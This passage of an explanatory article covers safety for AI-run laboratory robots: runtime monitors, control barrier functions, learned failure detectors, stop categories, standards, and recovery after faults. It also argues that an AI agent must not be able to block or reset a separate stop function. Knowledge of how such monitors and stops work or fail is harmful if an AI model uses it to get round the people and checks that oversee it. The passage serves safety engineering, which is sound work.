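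The same idea could apply to the state of the bench. A token for the acid transfer could be valid only while the beaker's weight and position match the values recorded during the check. The controller would read both again just before dispensing and block the transfer if either had changed.

Checking the record again protects only against changes that a sensor can detect. When the arm in the Hein Lab's test rig failed to pick up its vial, a second check would not have helped, because the gripper had no sensor to show that it was empty.

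## How is trouble detected while a machine is acting?

A command can pass every check and still go wrong once the machine starts moving. A gripper may lose its hold on a vial, or a reaction may give off heat that nobody expected. A runtime monitor watches an action in progress and can warn, correct or stop it. Laboratories and robots can combine several kinds:

| Kind of monitor | What it detects | How fast it reacts | What it misses |
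|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor limits and interlocks | A measurement beyond a fixed limit | Milliseconds, plus the sensor's own delay | Anything without a sensor, and wrong values within the limit |
| Comparison with expected behaviour | A gap between measurement and prediction | As soon as the gap exceeds the sensor's noise | Faults that leave the measurement unchanged |
| Camera inspection | Visible errors, such as a crooked rack | Often only after a step has ended | Hidden or colourless changes |
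| Learned failure detectors | Patterns typical of failed runs | Less than a millisecond to compute, but the pattern may take seconds to appear | Confident mistakes and unfamiliar conditions |

### Fixed limits

The simplest monitor compares one measurement with one limit. For example, a thermal cut-out switches off a heater when the temperature exceeds a set limit, and a light curtain stops a robot arm when a hand interrupts its beam. If such an interlock acts directly on the power supply, it works even when the agent's software has crashed.

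Damage can still occur before the sensor detects contact. In the earlier collision example, an error of 1 mm produced a force of 100 newtons. An arm moving at 100 mm per second covers that millimetre in 10 milliseconds. A controller that reads the force every 10 milliseconds might therefore not register the contact until the force has reached 100 newtons. At a tenth of the speed, the force would rise by only 10 newtons between readings.

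A fixed limit also doesn't detect a wrong value below it. A cut-out at 80 °C doesn't protect a sample that should stay at 20 °C but has reached 60 °C. Even if the cut-out switches the heater off at exactly 80 °C, the hot metal under the vessel may still heat the liquid past the limit.

### Slowing down before the limit

A controller can avoid this overshoot by reducing the heating as the temperature approaches the limit. *Safe-SDL* proposes control barrier functions for this purpose. A barrier function $h$ is positive in safe states and zero at the limit, so it measures the remaining margin. The controller may let the margin shrink, but only at a rate proportional to what is left:

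$$\frac{dh}{dt} \ge -\gamma h$$

The rate constant $\gamma$ determines how quickly the system may approach the limit.

Suppose a heated vessel stands in a room at 25 °C. Its temperature $T$ follows

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = u - 0.01\,(T - 25)$$

where $u$ is the heating in °C per second and the other term is the heat lost to the room. With a limit of 80 °C, the barrier function is $h = 80 - T$. The margin shrinks exactly as fast as the temperature rises, so the condition becomes

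$$u \le 0.01\,(T - 25) + \gamma\,(80 - T)$$

With $\gamma = 0.02$ per second, the controller permits the following heating:

| Temperature | Heat loss (°C per second) | Permitted rise (°C per second) | Maximum heating (°C per second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 °C | 0 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 60 °C | 0.35 | 0.40 | 0.75 |
| 70 °C | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.65 |
| 80 °C | 0.55 | 0 | 0.55 |

At 80 °C, the permitted heating only balances the heat loss, so the temperature can't rise any further.

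If an agent requests 1 °C per second at 70 °C and nothing intervenes, the vessel passes 80 °C after about 20 seconds and eventually reaches 125 °C. The barrier function reduces the heating to 0.65 °C per second and then lowers it further, so the vessel takes almost two minutes to reach 79 °C and never passes 80 °C. If the agent requests only 0.5 °C per second, the controller leaves the command unchanged.

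With several limits, such as temperature, pressure and distance from an obstacle, the controller looks for the permitted command closest to the one the agent requested:

$$u^* = \arg\min_u \lVert u - u_{\text{AI}} \rVert^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \frac{dh_j}{dt} \ge -\gamma h_j \ \text{ for every limit } j$$

A larger $\gamma$ interferes less with the experiment but limits heating later and more abruptly. With $\gamma = 0.2$, the heater could supply up to 2.45 °C per second at 70 °C and would have to respond much faster near the limit.

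The guarantee that the vessel stays below 80 °C is a mathematical one, and it depends on several assumptions:

- **The model is right.** If a reaction adds 0.1 °C per second that the model leaves out, the vessel can settle at 85 °C.
- **The sensor is right.** A thermometer that reads 3 °C too low would let the vessel settle at 81.5 °C.
- **The actuator is strong enough.** If the reaction adds 0.6 °C per second at 80 °C, switching the heater off doesn't help, because the vessel loses only 0.55. It would need active cooling. A heater switch that sticks in the "on" position causes the same problem.
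- **The controller acts continuously.** *Safe-SDL* acknowledges that laboratory commands are discrete. If the controller updated the heating only every two minutes, a vessel at 70 °C would receive 0.65 °C per second throughout and reach 84 °C.

A laboratory can allow for small errors by setting the software limit a few degrees below the dangerous temperature. A separate cut-out with its own thermometer would help with larger errors.

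For many robot tasks, nobody can write down $h$, because no simple formula separates a secure grasp from one that is about to slip. *TAIL-Safe* (Ahmed and Begum, 2026) trains a neural network to learn the boundary from failures in a digital twin, so no real hardware is damaged. When a robot's policy proposes an action outside the learned safe set, the system calculates a correction that leads back into it. On a real arm, policies that had failed when disturbed succeeded consistently with these corrections. But the accuracy of a learned boundary depends on its training data, so the guarantee is weaker than for the vessel.

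### Comparing measurements with expectations

Comparing thermometer readings with the vessel model's predictions can also help reveal errors in the model. At 70 °C, with heating of 0.65 °C per second, the temperature should rise by 0.2 °C per second. If an unexpected reaction adds another 0.1 °C per second, the reading will be about 1 °C above the prediction after 10 seconds. Even at the maximum permitted heating, the vessel wouldn't pass 80 °C for another 45 seconds. An alarm based on the difference between the reading and the prediction would therefore sound well before one set to go off at 80 °C.

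Small faults take longer to detect. Suppose a pump delivers 0.5 grams per second into a dish on a balance, and an alarm sounds when the reading differs from the expected value by 0.15 grams. A blocked tube triggers the alarm after 0.3 seconds, but a leak that loses 5% of the flow takes 6 seconds. The wrong liquid would never trigger it if the weight matched the expected value, just as RABIT could not detect the missing vial in the Hein Lab's tests.

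Laboratories also have many expectations that exist only as written rules for people. Yang, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *LabGuard*, used a language model to turn such rules into runtime monitors. One of their examples is a ban on mixing hydrochloric acid with sodium hypochlorite, the active ingredient of bleach. The model converts the rule into a record with six fields:

| Field | Value |
|---|---|
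| Type of rule | Chemical incompatibility |
| Substances | Hydrochloric acid, sodium hypochlorite |
| Actions to check | Pour, transfer, mix |
| Condition | The destination must not already contain an incompatible substance |
| Severity | High |
| Response | Block |

Ordinary code then applies the record, so no language model runs while the robot is moving. Whenever the robot's policy proposes a listed type of action, the monitor checks it against the current contents, volumes and temperatures. The monitor can allow, change or block the action.

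Yang and colleagues tested the monitors on 14 tasks in LabUtopia, a simulated laboratory. A policy had learned each task from about 50 demonstrations. The table shows some of the results, with the standard deviation across three repetitions with different random starting values (seeds).

| Task | Success without monitors | Success with monitors | Control steps changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pick up an object | 94.3 ± 4.2% | 95.0 ± 3.8% | 0.12% |
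| Pour | 50.0 ± 15.3% | 56.7 ± 11.5% | 0.31% |
| Heat a liquid | 33.3 ± 10.4% | 46.7 ± 11.5% | 0.29% |
| Clean a beaker | 8.3 ± 6.1% | 15.0 ± 9.2% | 0.42% |
| Average of all 14 tasks | 68.0% | 72.4% | 0.21% |

Success rose in every task, so the monitors probably didn't hinder the robot. The size of the gains is uncertain, because even the largest, for heating a liquid, is only about 1.5 times its standard error, and the paper reports 10 attempts per seed in one place and 30 in another.

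These runs don't show how much harm the monitors prevented, because only the monitors recorded violations, leaving no record for the unmonitored robot. In a separate test with scripted scenes, the monitors caught 41 of 70 unsafe scenes and raised false alarms in seven of 30 safe ones. When people supplied the correct records, the monitors caught 54. Catching the other 16 would require kinds of monitor that LabGuard doesn't have, such as one that tracks the heat of a reaction. LabGuard would therefore miss the unexpected reaction in the heated vessel.

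Yang and colleagues also report that unsafe events fell from 39.5% to 23.8% of runs, but this compares two ways of translating the rules, not a robot with and without monitors. In a better test of the monitors' effect, a poorly trained robot had to pour a liquid, and a separate program counted violations afterwards. Violations fell from 2.8 per attempt without monitors to 0.6 with them. Limits on the arm's movement alone reduced them to 0.9, so most of the benefit didn't depend on chemical knowledge.

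The simulator supplies the contents and temperature of every container without error. A real laboratory would have to measure them or rely on its records.

### Camera inspection

A camera can supply some of the missing information. Zhou, Veeramani and colleagues (2025), in *Localization, inspection, and reasoning (LIRA) module for autonomous workflows in self-driving laboratories*, added camera checks to a mobile robot at the University of Liverpool that carries racks and sample plates between instruments. After each placement, the following happens:

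1. The arm moves its camera to a fixed viewpoint and takes a picture.
2. A small vision-language model, which works with both images and text, judges whether the object is in place. If not, it gives the direction of the error and whether the robot can correct it.
3. If the object has only shifted, the robot pushes it in the opposite direction and takes another picture.
4. If the object has rotated, the workflow pauses and asks for a person.

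The researchers trained the model on 540 pictures of correctly and incorrectly placed objects. Before training, it correctly judged whether the object was in place in 77.7% of the test pictures but identified the direction of the error in only 25.5%. After training, these figures were 97.9% and 96.8%. In 200 further tests, the researchers moved racks and plates by hand, and LIRA was correct in 195. Three of the five errors involved a rack in front of a cluttered background.

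A complete run includes 11 placements. If the model has a 97.5% chance of judging each one correctly, the chance that it misjudges at least one is $1 - 0.975^{11}$, or about 24%. The true figure may be lower in ordinary work, where most placements are correct and perhaps easier to judge. In a separate eight-hour test, the robot made 600 pickups and insertions without a failure.

Even with the checks, a complete run took 873 seconds of arm movement, down from 1,367. The robot saved most of this time by using the camera to find its position at each station, which took 5 seconds instead of 53 by touch.

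LIRA inspects the result of a step after the step is done. This is early enough to catch a crooked rack, because the rack does no damage until an instrument lowers its needle into the wrong place. The same check after a pour would detect a spill only once it had happened.

General models without special training do worse. *LabRobFail* (2026) tested four openly available models, which correctly judged whether a chemistry robot had failed in only 47% to 60% of cases and identified the moment of failure in at most 14%. *From Sensing to Reasoning* tested general models on laboratory checks and instructions, and none exceeded 80% overall accuracy.

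Speed is another problem for large models. *BioMARS* (2025), a robotic system for biology experiments, therefore uses a fast image model to recognise each step in less than a second, and a slower vision-language model to examine only the pictures that look unusual. This saves time, but the slower model cannot catch errors that the fast one misses.

### Detectors that learn from the robot's own policy

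A camera check requires someone to decide what to inspect, while learned failure detectors look for signs that a run as a whole is going wrong. *SAFE* (2025) describes one for vision-language-action models. At each decision, it takes the model's internal values just before they are converted into a movement. A small neural network, trained on successful and failed runs, turns these values into a failure score $s_t$. This adds less than a millisecond.

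The alarm sounds when the score exceeds a threshold that varies over the run:

$$s_t > \mu_t + b_t$$

Here $\mu_t$ is the average score of successful runs at time $t$, and $b_t$ is a margin. A statistical method called conformal prediction sets the margin from a separate group of successful runs. If the user sets $\alpha$ to 0.1, for example, at most 10% of new successful runs should set off an alarm at any point during the run. This guarantee holds only if the new runs resemble those used to set the margin, and it does not limit how many failures are missed.

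The researchers tested SAFE on a real robot arm with 13 tasks, using 30 successful and 30 failed runs of each, and kept three of the tasks out of training. In random pairs of one failed and one successful run, the better version of SAFE gave the failed run the higher score 86.8% of the time for familiar tasks and 64.2% for new ones, compared with 50% for guessing.

These percentages allow a rough estimate of detection rates. If the scores of failed and successful runs follow bell curves of equal width, and the user accepts false alarms in 5% of successful runs, SAFE would detect about 47% of failures in familiar tasks and 13% in new ones. In three of SAFE's five test settings, new tasks also caused more false alarms than the chosen $\alpha$ allowed.

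Training a detector on failures is a drawback when each failure may ruin a sample. *Can We Detect Failures Without Failure Data?* (Xu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) describes FAIL-Detect, which learns only from successful runs. Its best-performing score measures how unusual the current camera images and robot position are compared with those runs. The threshold for this score works as it does in SAFE. In tests such as folding a towel, FAIL-Detect was faster and more accurate than earlier detectors.

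However, an unusual situation isn't always a failure, especially for a robot that regularly receives new tasks. SAFE adapted FAIL-Detect's score to its own real-robot test and trained it on failures as well. The score ranked the failed run above the successful one in 64.4% of pairs for familiar tasks and 52.2% for new ones, where guessing would give 50%.

Detectors also get worse when conditions change. In *SAFECAST*, Rajaprakash, Prajapati and colleagues (2026) tested SAFE with clutter, different lighting and reworded instructions. They then added runs with such changes to its training data and to the runs used to set its alarm threshold. On a real robot running the policy $\pi_0$, this raised the F1 score, which is high only if a detector finds most failures and most of its alarms are right, from 0.41 to 0.54. A detector that sounded an alarm in every run would have scored 0.73, because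 more than half of the runs failed. Neither version of SAFE was reliable enough to protect an irreplaceable sample.

Some failures produce few signs that a detector can pick up. *VLA-FAIL* (2026) combines two signals, one of which is whether the robot's successive plans agree. A robot that is firmly gripping the wrong object may still plan consistently, in which case the alarm comes late or not at all.

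High scores for failure detectors in simulation can be misleading. Many simulators end a run as soon as the robot succeeds but let failed runs continue to the time limit, so a detector can separate the two perfectly just by measuring how long they last. *Paraphrase Consensus Is Not Self-Consistency* (2026) found that a simple consistency check achieved a perfect score this way. SAFE avoided the problem by comparing all runs of a task at the same point in time.

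### Why most alarms can be false

Half of the runs in SAFE's real-robot test were failures. In a working laboratory, serious faults should be much rarer, and this changes what an alarm means. If $p$ is the share of runs that fail, $d$ the share of failures that the detector finds and $f$ the share of good runs with a false alarm, then

$$\text{share of alarms that are real} = \frac{d\,p}{d\,p + f\,(1-p)}$$

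Suppose a detector finds 90% of failures and has a false alarm in 5% of good runs. Over 10,000 runs, it would perform as follows:

| Runs that fail | Real alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4,500 | 250 | 95% |
| 10% | 900 | 450 | 67% |
| 1% | 90 | 495 | 15% |
| 0.1% | 9 | about 500 | 1.8% |

The detector is the same in every row. When one run in a thousand fails, only about one alarm in 57 is real, because any of the other 999 runs can produce a false alarm.

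Whether 500 false alarms are acceptable depends on what the laboratory could lose. If each one takes someone two minutes to deal with, together they take about 17 hours. That is a good use of time if it saves nine samples that each took a week to make, but not if the samples are easy to replace, such as water.

A second check can remove many false alarms. If it has the same error rates as the first and its errors are independent, requiring both to raise an alarm leaves about 25 false alarms in the last row, and about a quarter of the remaining alarms are real. But this rule catches only 81% of failures, and waiting for the second check takes time. The errors also won't be independent if both checks use the same badly lit camera.

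### Alarms that come too late

An alarm prevents harm only if there is enough time left to act on it:

$$t_{\text{alarm}} + t_{\text{response}} < t_{\text{harm}}$$

Without a barrier function, the heated vessel took 20 seconds to heat from 70 °C to its limit, which is enough time for most monitors. A vial that slips from a gripper 30 cm above the bench lands in a quarter of a second. To save the vial, a detector would have to detect the weakening grip, because detecting the fall only leaves time to report the broken glass.

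Researchers disagree about how early current detectors raise the alarm. In its own tests, SAFE often did so before the point where people judged that the run had failed. In one simulated setting, it predicted 40% of the failures after the first time step, when a robot has usually done nothing irreversible. But *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) found that a version of SAFE was late on average in three of four settings, by 27% of the run's length in the worst case. The new detector in that paper was slightly early in all four.

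Part of the disagreement may come from how each team defined the moment of failure. When a robot got stuck or kept missing an object, SAFE's annotators marked the failure only after a few seconds or several attempts, which makes an alarm look earlier. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* used GPT-5.2 to mark the moment. Neither definition quite suits irreversible harm. If a robot knocks over a flask and then spends ten seconds failing to pick it up, a useful alarm had to come before the flask fell.

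Averages can also hide late alarms. *FailureSpot* (2026) reports that its alarms came before the average time of failure, but some may still have come after the failure in their own run. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) uses a stricter measure, which counts a detection as early only if it comes no later than the failure in the same run. There may be little time to raise an alarm, since 57% of the failures on the real robot in that study were failed grasps, which happened on average 4.7 seconds into the run.

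Counting every spill a monitor detects can give a much higher figure than counting only those it detects in time to prevent. If a detector finds 90% of spills but only 40% of those alarms come before the liquid leaves the container, it can prevent at most 36% of spills, even if the robot always responds correctly. *RESCUE* (2026) therefore recommends testing monitors together with the interventions they trigger. A timely alarm may still be useless if the robot only freezes its arm, because a bottle held at a tilt keeps pouring.

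## When is stopping the safe response?

Stopping a robot is safe if the robot and its materials can then stay as they are. This is usually true of an empty arm, but not of a tilted bottle or a hot mixture. Stopping can mean halting the agent's commands, cutting the power, or bringing the equipment to a safe state, in which people can leave the machine and its materials alone without further harm.

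| Equipment | The agent sends no more commands | The power goes off | Safe state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heater with a thermostat | It holds the last temperature setting | It stops heating, but a reaction may continue | The contents are cool and no longer react |
| Syringe pump | It finishes the dose it has started | It stops, but liquid may still siphon through the tube | The pump is off and a valve has closed the tube |
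| Gripper | It keeps its grip | It holds or lets go, depending on its design | The container stands upright on a tray |
| Incubator with living cells | It keeps the cells warm | The cells slowly cool | The incubator has power and the cells are inside |

Closing the agent's program has only the effects listed in the second column. For the incubator, that effect is also the safest result, and cutting the power would do harm.

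### Stop categories for a robot arm

IEC 60204-1, an international standard for the electrical equipment of machines, defines three stop categories. Universal Robots, a manufacturer of robot arms, uses all three:

- Category 0 removes the power immediately. If the arm exceeds a safety limit, for example, each joint brakes as fast as it can. According to Universal Robots' *Glossary*, the arm may leave its programmed path as a result.
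- Category 1 brings the arm to a controlled stop and then removes the power. When someone presses the red emergency button, the arm brakes along its programmed path and loses power once it stands still.
- Category 2 is a controlled stop that leaves the power on. When a scanner detects a person nearby, the arm stops and holds its position. In the version that Rainbow Robotics' *Stop category* describes, the controller then watches for movement and starts a category 0 stop if the arm shifts.

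Cutting power doesn't always stop a machine quickly. A motor without a brake coasts, and Schneider Electric's *Definitions* notes that outside forces can affect how long it takes to stop. For instance, gravity could keep pulling down a vertical axis that has no brake.

A person triggers an emergency stop, usually with a button, while a sensor such as a light curtain triggers a protective stop. The trigger does not determine the stop category. Universal Robots uses category 1 for emergency stops and category 2 for protective stops, but on an ABB controller both start a category 0 or 1 stop, according to ManualsLib's *Protective stop and emergency stop*. An emergency button is little use in a laboratory that runs at night with nobody in the room.

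How hard the arm should brake depends on what it is carrying. Suppose it moves an open beaker of radius $r = 2$ cm at a speed of $v = 250$ mm per second. If it brakes with deceleration $a$, its stopping distance $d$ and the rise $h$ of the liquid at the beaker's edge are roughly

$$d = \frac{v^2}{2a}, \qquad h = \frac{r\,a}{g}$$

where $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. At 5 m/s², the arm stops within 6 mm but the liquid rises by 1 cm. At 0.5 m/s², the liquid rises by only 1 mm but the arm travels 6 cm. If a hand is 3 cm away, the hard stop is better when the beaker contains water. When it contains concentrated acid, both stops could injure someone, so the laboratory should make the arm move more slowly or keep people out of its path.

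### A reaction that continues after the stop

The heated vessel from the monitoring example has a limit of 80 °C and loses heat to a room at 25 °C. Suppose a reaction in it adds 0.8 °C per second. With the heater off, the temperature $T$ follows

$$\frac{dT}{dt} = 0.8 - 0.01\,(T - 25)$$

The temperature stops rising only when the heat loss equals the reaction's heat, at $25 + 0.8/0.01 = 105$ °C. If the heater shuts off at 70 °C, the vessel passes its limit about 34 seconds later. Cutting all power would make this worse if it stopped a cooling pump.

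The laboratory therefore has to prepare another response before the reaction starts. At 80 °C the vessel loses 0.55 °C per second to the room, so a cooler must remove at least another 0.25 °C per second to hold it there. The cooler also has to start in time. One that removes 0.35 °C per second can hold the vessel at 70 °C. If it starts 20 seconds after the heater goes off, the temperature peaks at about 76 °C. If it starts after 40 seconds, the vessel is already above 81 °C.

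These figures are optimistic, because most reactions speed up as they get hotter. A common rule of thumb is that the rate doubles with every 10 °C. If the reaction adds 0.8 °C per second at 70 °C and follows this rule, the vessel reaches 80 °C in about 17 seconds. The cooler would then have to remove 1.05 °C per second, more than four times the earlier figure.

Another option is quenching, which means adding something that stops the reaction. This is often irreversible, so a false alarm could ruin the batch. A laboratory could try cooling first and quench only if the temperature keeps rising, as long as this leaves enough time for the quench to work.

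A smaller dose may avoid the problem. If the heat is proportional to the amount of reagent and the rate doesn't depend on temperature, half the dose adds 0.4 °C per second and the vessel settles at 65 °C without cooling. The laboratory could also add the full dose gradually. Suppose each millilitre can heat the vessel by at most 2 °C. If the vessel is at 70 °C and never contains more than 5 ml of unreacted reagent, switching off the pump and the heater is enough to keep it within the limit. This requires checking that each portion has reacted before adding more, because reagent can build up in a mixture that is too cold to react and then react all at once.

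### Falling, gripping and waiting

A walking robot needs power to stay upright, so a category 0 stop, which cuts power immediately, can make it fall. In Machine Design's *Beyond the Collision*, Nathan Bivans of FORT Robotics argues that such a stop can be more dangerous than the hazard that triggered it. His example is a 150-pound (68 kg) humanoid robot. If its centre of gravity drops by 0.8 m, the fall releases about 530 joules, roughly the energy of a 5 kg dumbbell dropped from 11 m.

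Bivans recommends a controlled descent, in which the robot uses its motors to lower itself. FORT Robotics sells safety systems, so he has a commercial interest, but his point about gravity is sound. However, a controlled descent won't work if the balance software has failed. People should therefore keep a distance of at least the robot's height plus the length of anything it is carrying.

A gripper that holds a bottle of acid shouldn't let go when its power fails. Some grippers close with a spring and need power only to open, so they keep holding the bottle without power. But even with a firm grip, freezing the arm isn't safe if the bottle is tilted and pouring. If the acid pours at 5 ml per second, a frozen arm will spill 100 ml in 20 seconds, while an arm that takes one second to turn the bottle upright will spill about 5 ml.

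The arm should turn the bottle before the controller starts monitoring standstill, because in a design like Rainbow Robotics' any later movement would trigger a category 0 stop. A gripper that stays closed on someone's hand does harm, so people also need a way to open it without power.

Waiting may harm a biological sample. Suppose a plate of cells can survive 30 minutes outside its incubator, and the person on call needs 45 minutes to arrive. Pausing the robot with the plate on the bench would kill the cells. If nobody is in danger, the robot should return the plate to the incubator before stopping.

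False alarms also do more harm if every pause ruins a sample. With the earlier detector's 500 false alarms for every nine real ones, stopping at each alarm would spoil about 500 good samples. It would be better to keep the run going during a second check and reserve immediate stops for dangers to people or equipment.

### What the standards and the law require

The main safety standard for industrial robots is ISO 10218, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) revised in February 2025. ISO's *Robotics — Safety requirements — Part 1* covers emergency, protective and normal stops, and how to measure stopping time and distance. According to IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots*, the normal stop is a new safety function for occasions such as the end of a shift. It should stop the robot without unintentionally releasing its load, so that people have less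 reason to misuse the emergency stop.

IBF Solutions also reports that, by default, an emergency stop must meet performance level c and a protective stop the stricter level d. Level c allows fewer than three dangerous failures per million hours and level d fewer than one. Over a year of continuous use, the chance of a dangerous failure is therefore up to about 2.6% at level c and 0.9% at level d. The stricter default for protective stops is reasonable because they often have to work without anyone noticing the danger. Designers can choose other levels if they do a more detailed risk assessment.

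ISO counts laboratories as industrial environments, but its standard doesn't cover hazards from loads such as acids, or from the movement of a mobile platform. A laboratory that buys an arm that meets the standard still has to work out what happens to any acid the arm is carrying when it stops.

ISO is drafting a separate standard for robots that must balance, ISO 25785-1 (*Robotics — Safety requirements for dynamically stable industrial mobile robots*). ISO proposed it because the existing standards for industrial robots, driverless trucks and service robots don't cover these machines when they work in industry. The draft defines them as robots that need active control to stay balanced and could become unstable without power, so cutting the power may not be safe. The public summary doesn't specify how such a robot should stop, and it excludes dangerous loads such as acids from the standard's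 scope. In June 2026 the standard was still a committee draft under consultation, so its requirements could change.

Other bodies' work on humanoid standards is also at an early stage. *The Future of Humanoid Standards* (Prather) describes an 18-month study by the engineering association IEEE that calls for new tests of stability and falls. *我国拟制定标准规范人形机器人伦理设计要求* (周 and 张, 2026) reports that China's industry ministry announced a one-week consultation on 2 December 2026 about plans for mandatory humanoid standards, including ones for mechanical and electrical safety.

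In the European Union, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, will apply from 20 January 2027. Its main requirements for stopping are:

- A normal stop must bring the machine safely to a complete standstill and then cut the energy to the parts that move it. If an operational stop leaves the energy on, the machine must monitor and maintain the standstill.
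- An emergency stop must act "as quickly as possible, without creating additional risks", and trigger protective movements where necessary. Releasing the button must not restart the machine.
- A power or network failure must not make the machine drop what it is holding or prevent it from stopping.
- A remote supervisor of an autonomous mobile machine must be able to stop it or move it to a safe position and state.

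The rule about protective movements seems to allow a controlled descent. The Regulation also exempts a machine's travelling movement from its ordinary stopping rules. It instead requires self-propelled machines to slow down, stop and stay still safely under all the loads, speeds and ground conditions for which they are designed.

The Regulation defines a hazard as a possible source of injury or damage to health, so a stop that spoils cells without endangering anyone would not be a hazard. It also exempts machinery specially designed for research and for temporary use in laboratories. The exemption could cover a rig that researchers build for one project, but probably not an ordinary commercial robot arm.

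Manufacturers still face some uncertainty. According to IBF Solutions, the EU listed the new ISO 10218 in September 2026 under the older Machinery Directive, which the Regulation replaces in January 2027. Manufacturers can therefore presume that a robot that complies with the standard meets the Directive's requirements, but not the Regulation's. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026) explains that more detailed rules for AI in machinery are due by 2 August 2028, but the general safety requirements apply from January.

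### Why the AI model should not control the stop

A machine may need to stop because of its AI model. If the model mistakes a hand for a tool, it will not detect the need to stop the arm. It may also respond too slowly. An arm moving at 250 mm per second travels half a metre if a model takes two seconds to respond, but only 2.5 cm if a simple circuit responds in a tenth of a second. The computer running the model can also crash or lose its network connection.

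A separate stop function avoids these problems and is easier to test because it has few inputs and outputs. The agent may still request a stop, but it shouldn't be able to block or reset one. The European Union requires that faults in a control system's hardware or logic do not create hazards, and that a machine does not change its safety settings dangerously while it learns. The Regulation doesn't ban machine learning from safety functions, but the European Parliament's summary lists self-evolving safety components among the products that need an independent assessment.

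The disadvantage of a simple stop function is that it uses little information about the situation. Bivans argues that such systems too often respond as if the worst case applied, and he wants safety systems that account for the robot's surroundings and task. This could prevent unnecessary stops, but it would make the system harder to test. A laboratory could use a more complex system to slow or redirect the robot early and keep a simple one as the last resort. For the heated vessel, the simple system should have its own thermometer and power supply, and it should switch off the heater and start the cooling.

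A stop function that runs on separate software can still fail together with the main controller if both depend on the same parts. Suppose the controller fails dangerously in one run in 1,000, and the stop function fails one time in 1,000 when it is needed. If the failures are independent, both fail in one run in a million. But if 10% of the controller's dangerous failures also disable the stop function because they share a power supply, both fail in about one run in 10,000.

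To trust the stop function, a laboratory needs to test it under the conditions in which it might have to work:

1. Trigger every button and sensor in every operating mode, with the arm at full speed and carrying its heaviest load. Measure the time and distance until it stands still.
2. Repeat this while the agent's software is frozen, and again while it keeps sending movement commands.
3. Disconnect the power and the network separately. Check that the gripper holds its load and the cooling starts.
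4. Disable individual sensors and switches to see whether the machine still stops.
5. Release the emergency button and check that nothing restarts.

The first tests can use water instead of acid. For the vessel, an electric heater can imitate the reaction by warming water at 0.8 °C per second, and faster as the temperature rises. This shows whether the cooling is strong enough, without risking a runaway reaction. Testing whether a quench would work still requires a small amount of the real mixture.

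The laboratory also has to repeat the tests, because a stuck switch may go unnoticed until someone needs it. If hidden faults appear at a rate of $\lambda$ per hour and the laboratory tests every $\tau$ hours, the average chance that the stop isn't working is about $\lambda\tau/2$. With three faults per million hours, this chance is 1.3% for yearly tests and 0.1% for monthly ones. Testing hard stops every hour would reduce it further but would wear out the brakes.

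## How do laboratories and robots recover after a failure?

After a machine has stopped safely, a person or the control software has to decide how to continue. Recovery means reaching a condition from which useful work can resume, even if it differs from the one before the failure.

### Six options and what they assume

| Option | Example | What has to be true |
|---|---|---|
| Retry | The robot reaches again for a pipette tip it missed | The cause was temporary, and the first attempt changed nothing |
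| Retry differently | The pipette draws a thick liquid more slowly | The settings caused the fault, and the material is still good |
| Repair the scene | The robot pushes a shifted rack back into place | The robot can find and reach everything that moved |
| Restart the device | The software reconnects a pump that dropped off the network | The fault lies in the device or its software, and the sample can wait |
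| Discard and begin again | The robot takes a fresh plate | The laboratory has spare material, and the cause has gone |
| Call a person | A technician realigns an ion source | Someone can arrive before the materials spoil |

The options near the top are quick and use few resources, but they depend on the most assumptions about the fault. A robot that fails to pick up a pipette tip can retry because the tip is normally still in its rack, but a retry doesn't suit a vial that the robot has dropped.

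Restarting a device can change things on the bench. A stepper motor's controller loses its count of steps when the power goes off, so many devices drive to an end stop on start-up to find their position again. A syringe pump that does this may push out whatever is in the syringe.

Beginning again doesn't help if the cause remains, as with a contaminated stock solution.

### From the error to a decision

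The same error can call for different responses. For example, a pump that should add 5 ml of reagent to a beaker might report an error partway through. The laboratory could then proceed as follows:

1. **Establish the real state.** The log shows only that the command failed. A balance under the beaker shows that 2 ml have arrived.
2. **Diagnose the fault.** A blocked tube, an empty bottle and a lost network connection could all produce this error. A pressure sensor or a camera may help to tell them apart.
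3. **Check that the recovery can't add harm.** If the tube is blocked, pumping harder could burst a connector. If only the connection failed, repeating the original command would bring the total to 7 ml.
4. **Act within limits.** The pump adds the missing 3 ml, and the software allows one attempt.
5. **Verify the result with a separate measurement.** The pump's own count of motor steps would look right even if the tube had leaked, so the balance has to confirm the 5 ml.

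The third step matters much more in a laboratory than in software. Let $q$ be the chance that a retry works, $c$ the value of the material it would save, and $D$ the extra damage if it fails. The retry is worthwhile only if

$$q\,c > (1-q)\,D, \quad \text{or} \quad q > \frac{D}{c+D}$$

When a program repeats a failed request for a web page, another failure does almost no damage, so retrying is worthwhile even if it will probably fail. If a laboratory can instead use a fresh portion of a sample for €2, and a failed retry does €10 of damage, retrying is worthwhile only if it works more than 83% of the time.

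### Bubbles in a protein solution

In a pilot at Genentech, Anthropic's model Claude ran a protein test through the Model Hardware Standard. According to noze, Claude recovered without help when the robot failed to pick up a tip or detect a liquid. These faults did not change the sample.

Bubbles take up space in the pipette, so the robot draws the wrong volume. They also interfere with the sensors that detect the liquid's surface and distort the light measurement at the end of the test. According to Anthropic, Claude needed the researchers' guidance to recognize the resulting errors as a physical failure rather than a software bug, and its retries in the same well only made more bubbles.

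Each attempt stirred the liquid in the well, so the second attempt tested the new settings on a foamier sample. Its failure was therefore weak evidence of whether the new settings were better. Changing a parameter and running the command again is a sensible way to find a bug in software, where a failed command often leaves the data unchanged.

The researchers advised moving to a clean well, which uses another portion of the solution and leaves the bubbles in the first well. Claude followed this advice for the rest of the run, and the lesson became part of a set of reusable instructions for handling liquids. Those instructions should help with bubbles, but they may not help when a different physical fault looks like a software bug.

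At Tetsuwan Scientific, another early user of the standard, a camera detected bubbles in a tube held by a robot arm. The system looked for other devices on the network and sent staff a message proposing a gentle spin in a centrifuge, noze reports. Spinning can drive bubbles out of a liquid, so the proposal addressed the cause. A person could reject it before anything moved.

### A laser that does not follow its knob

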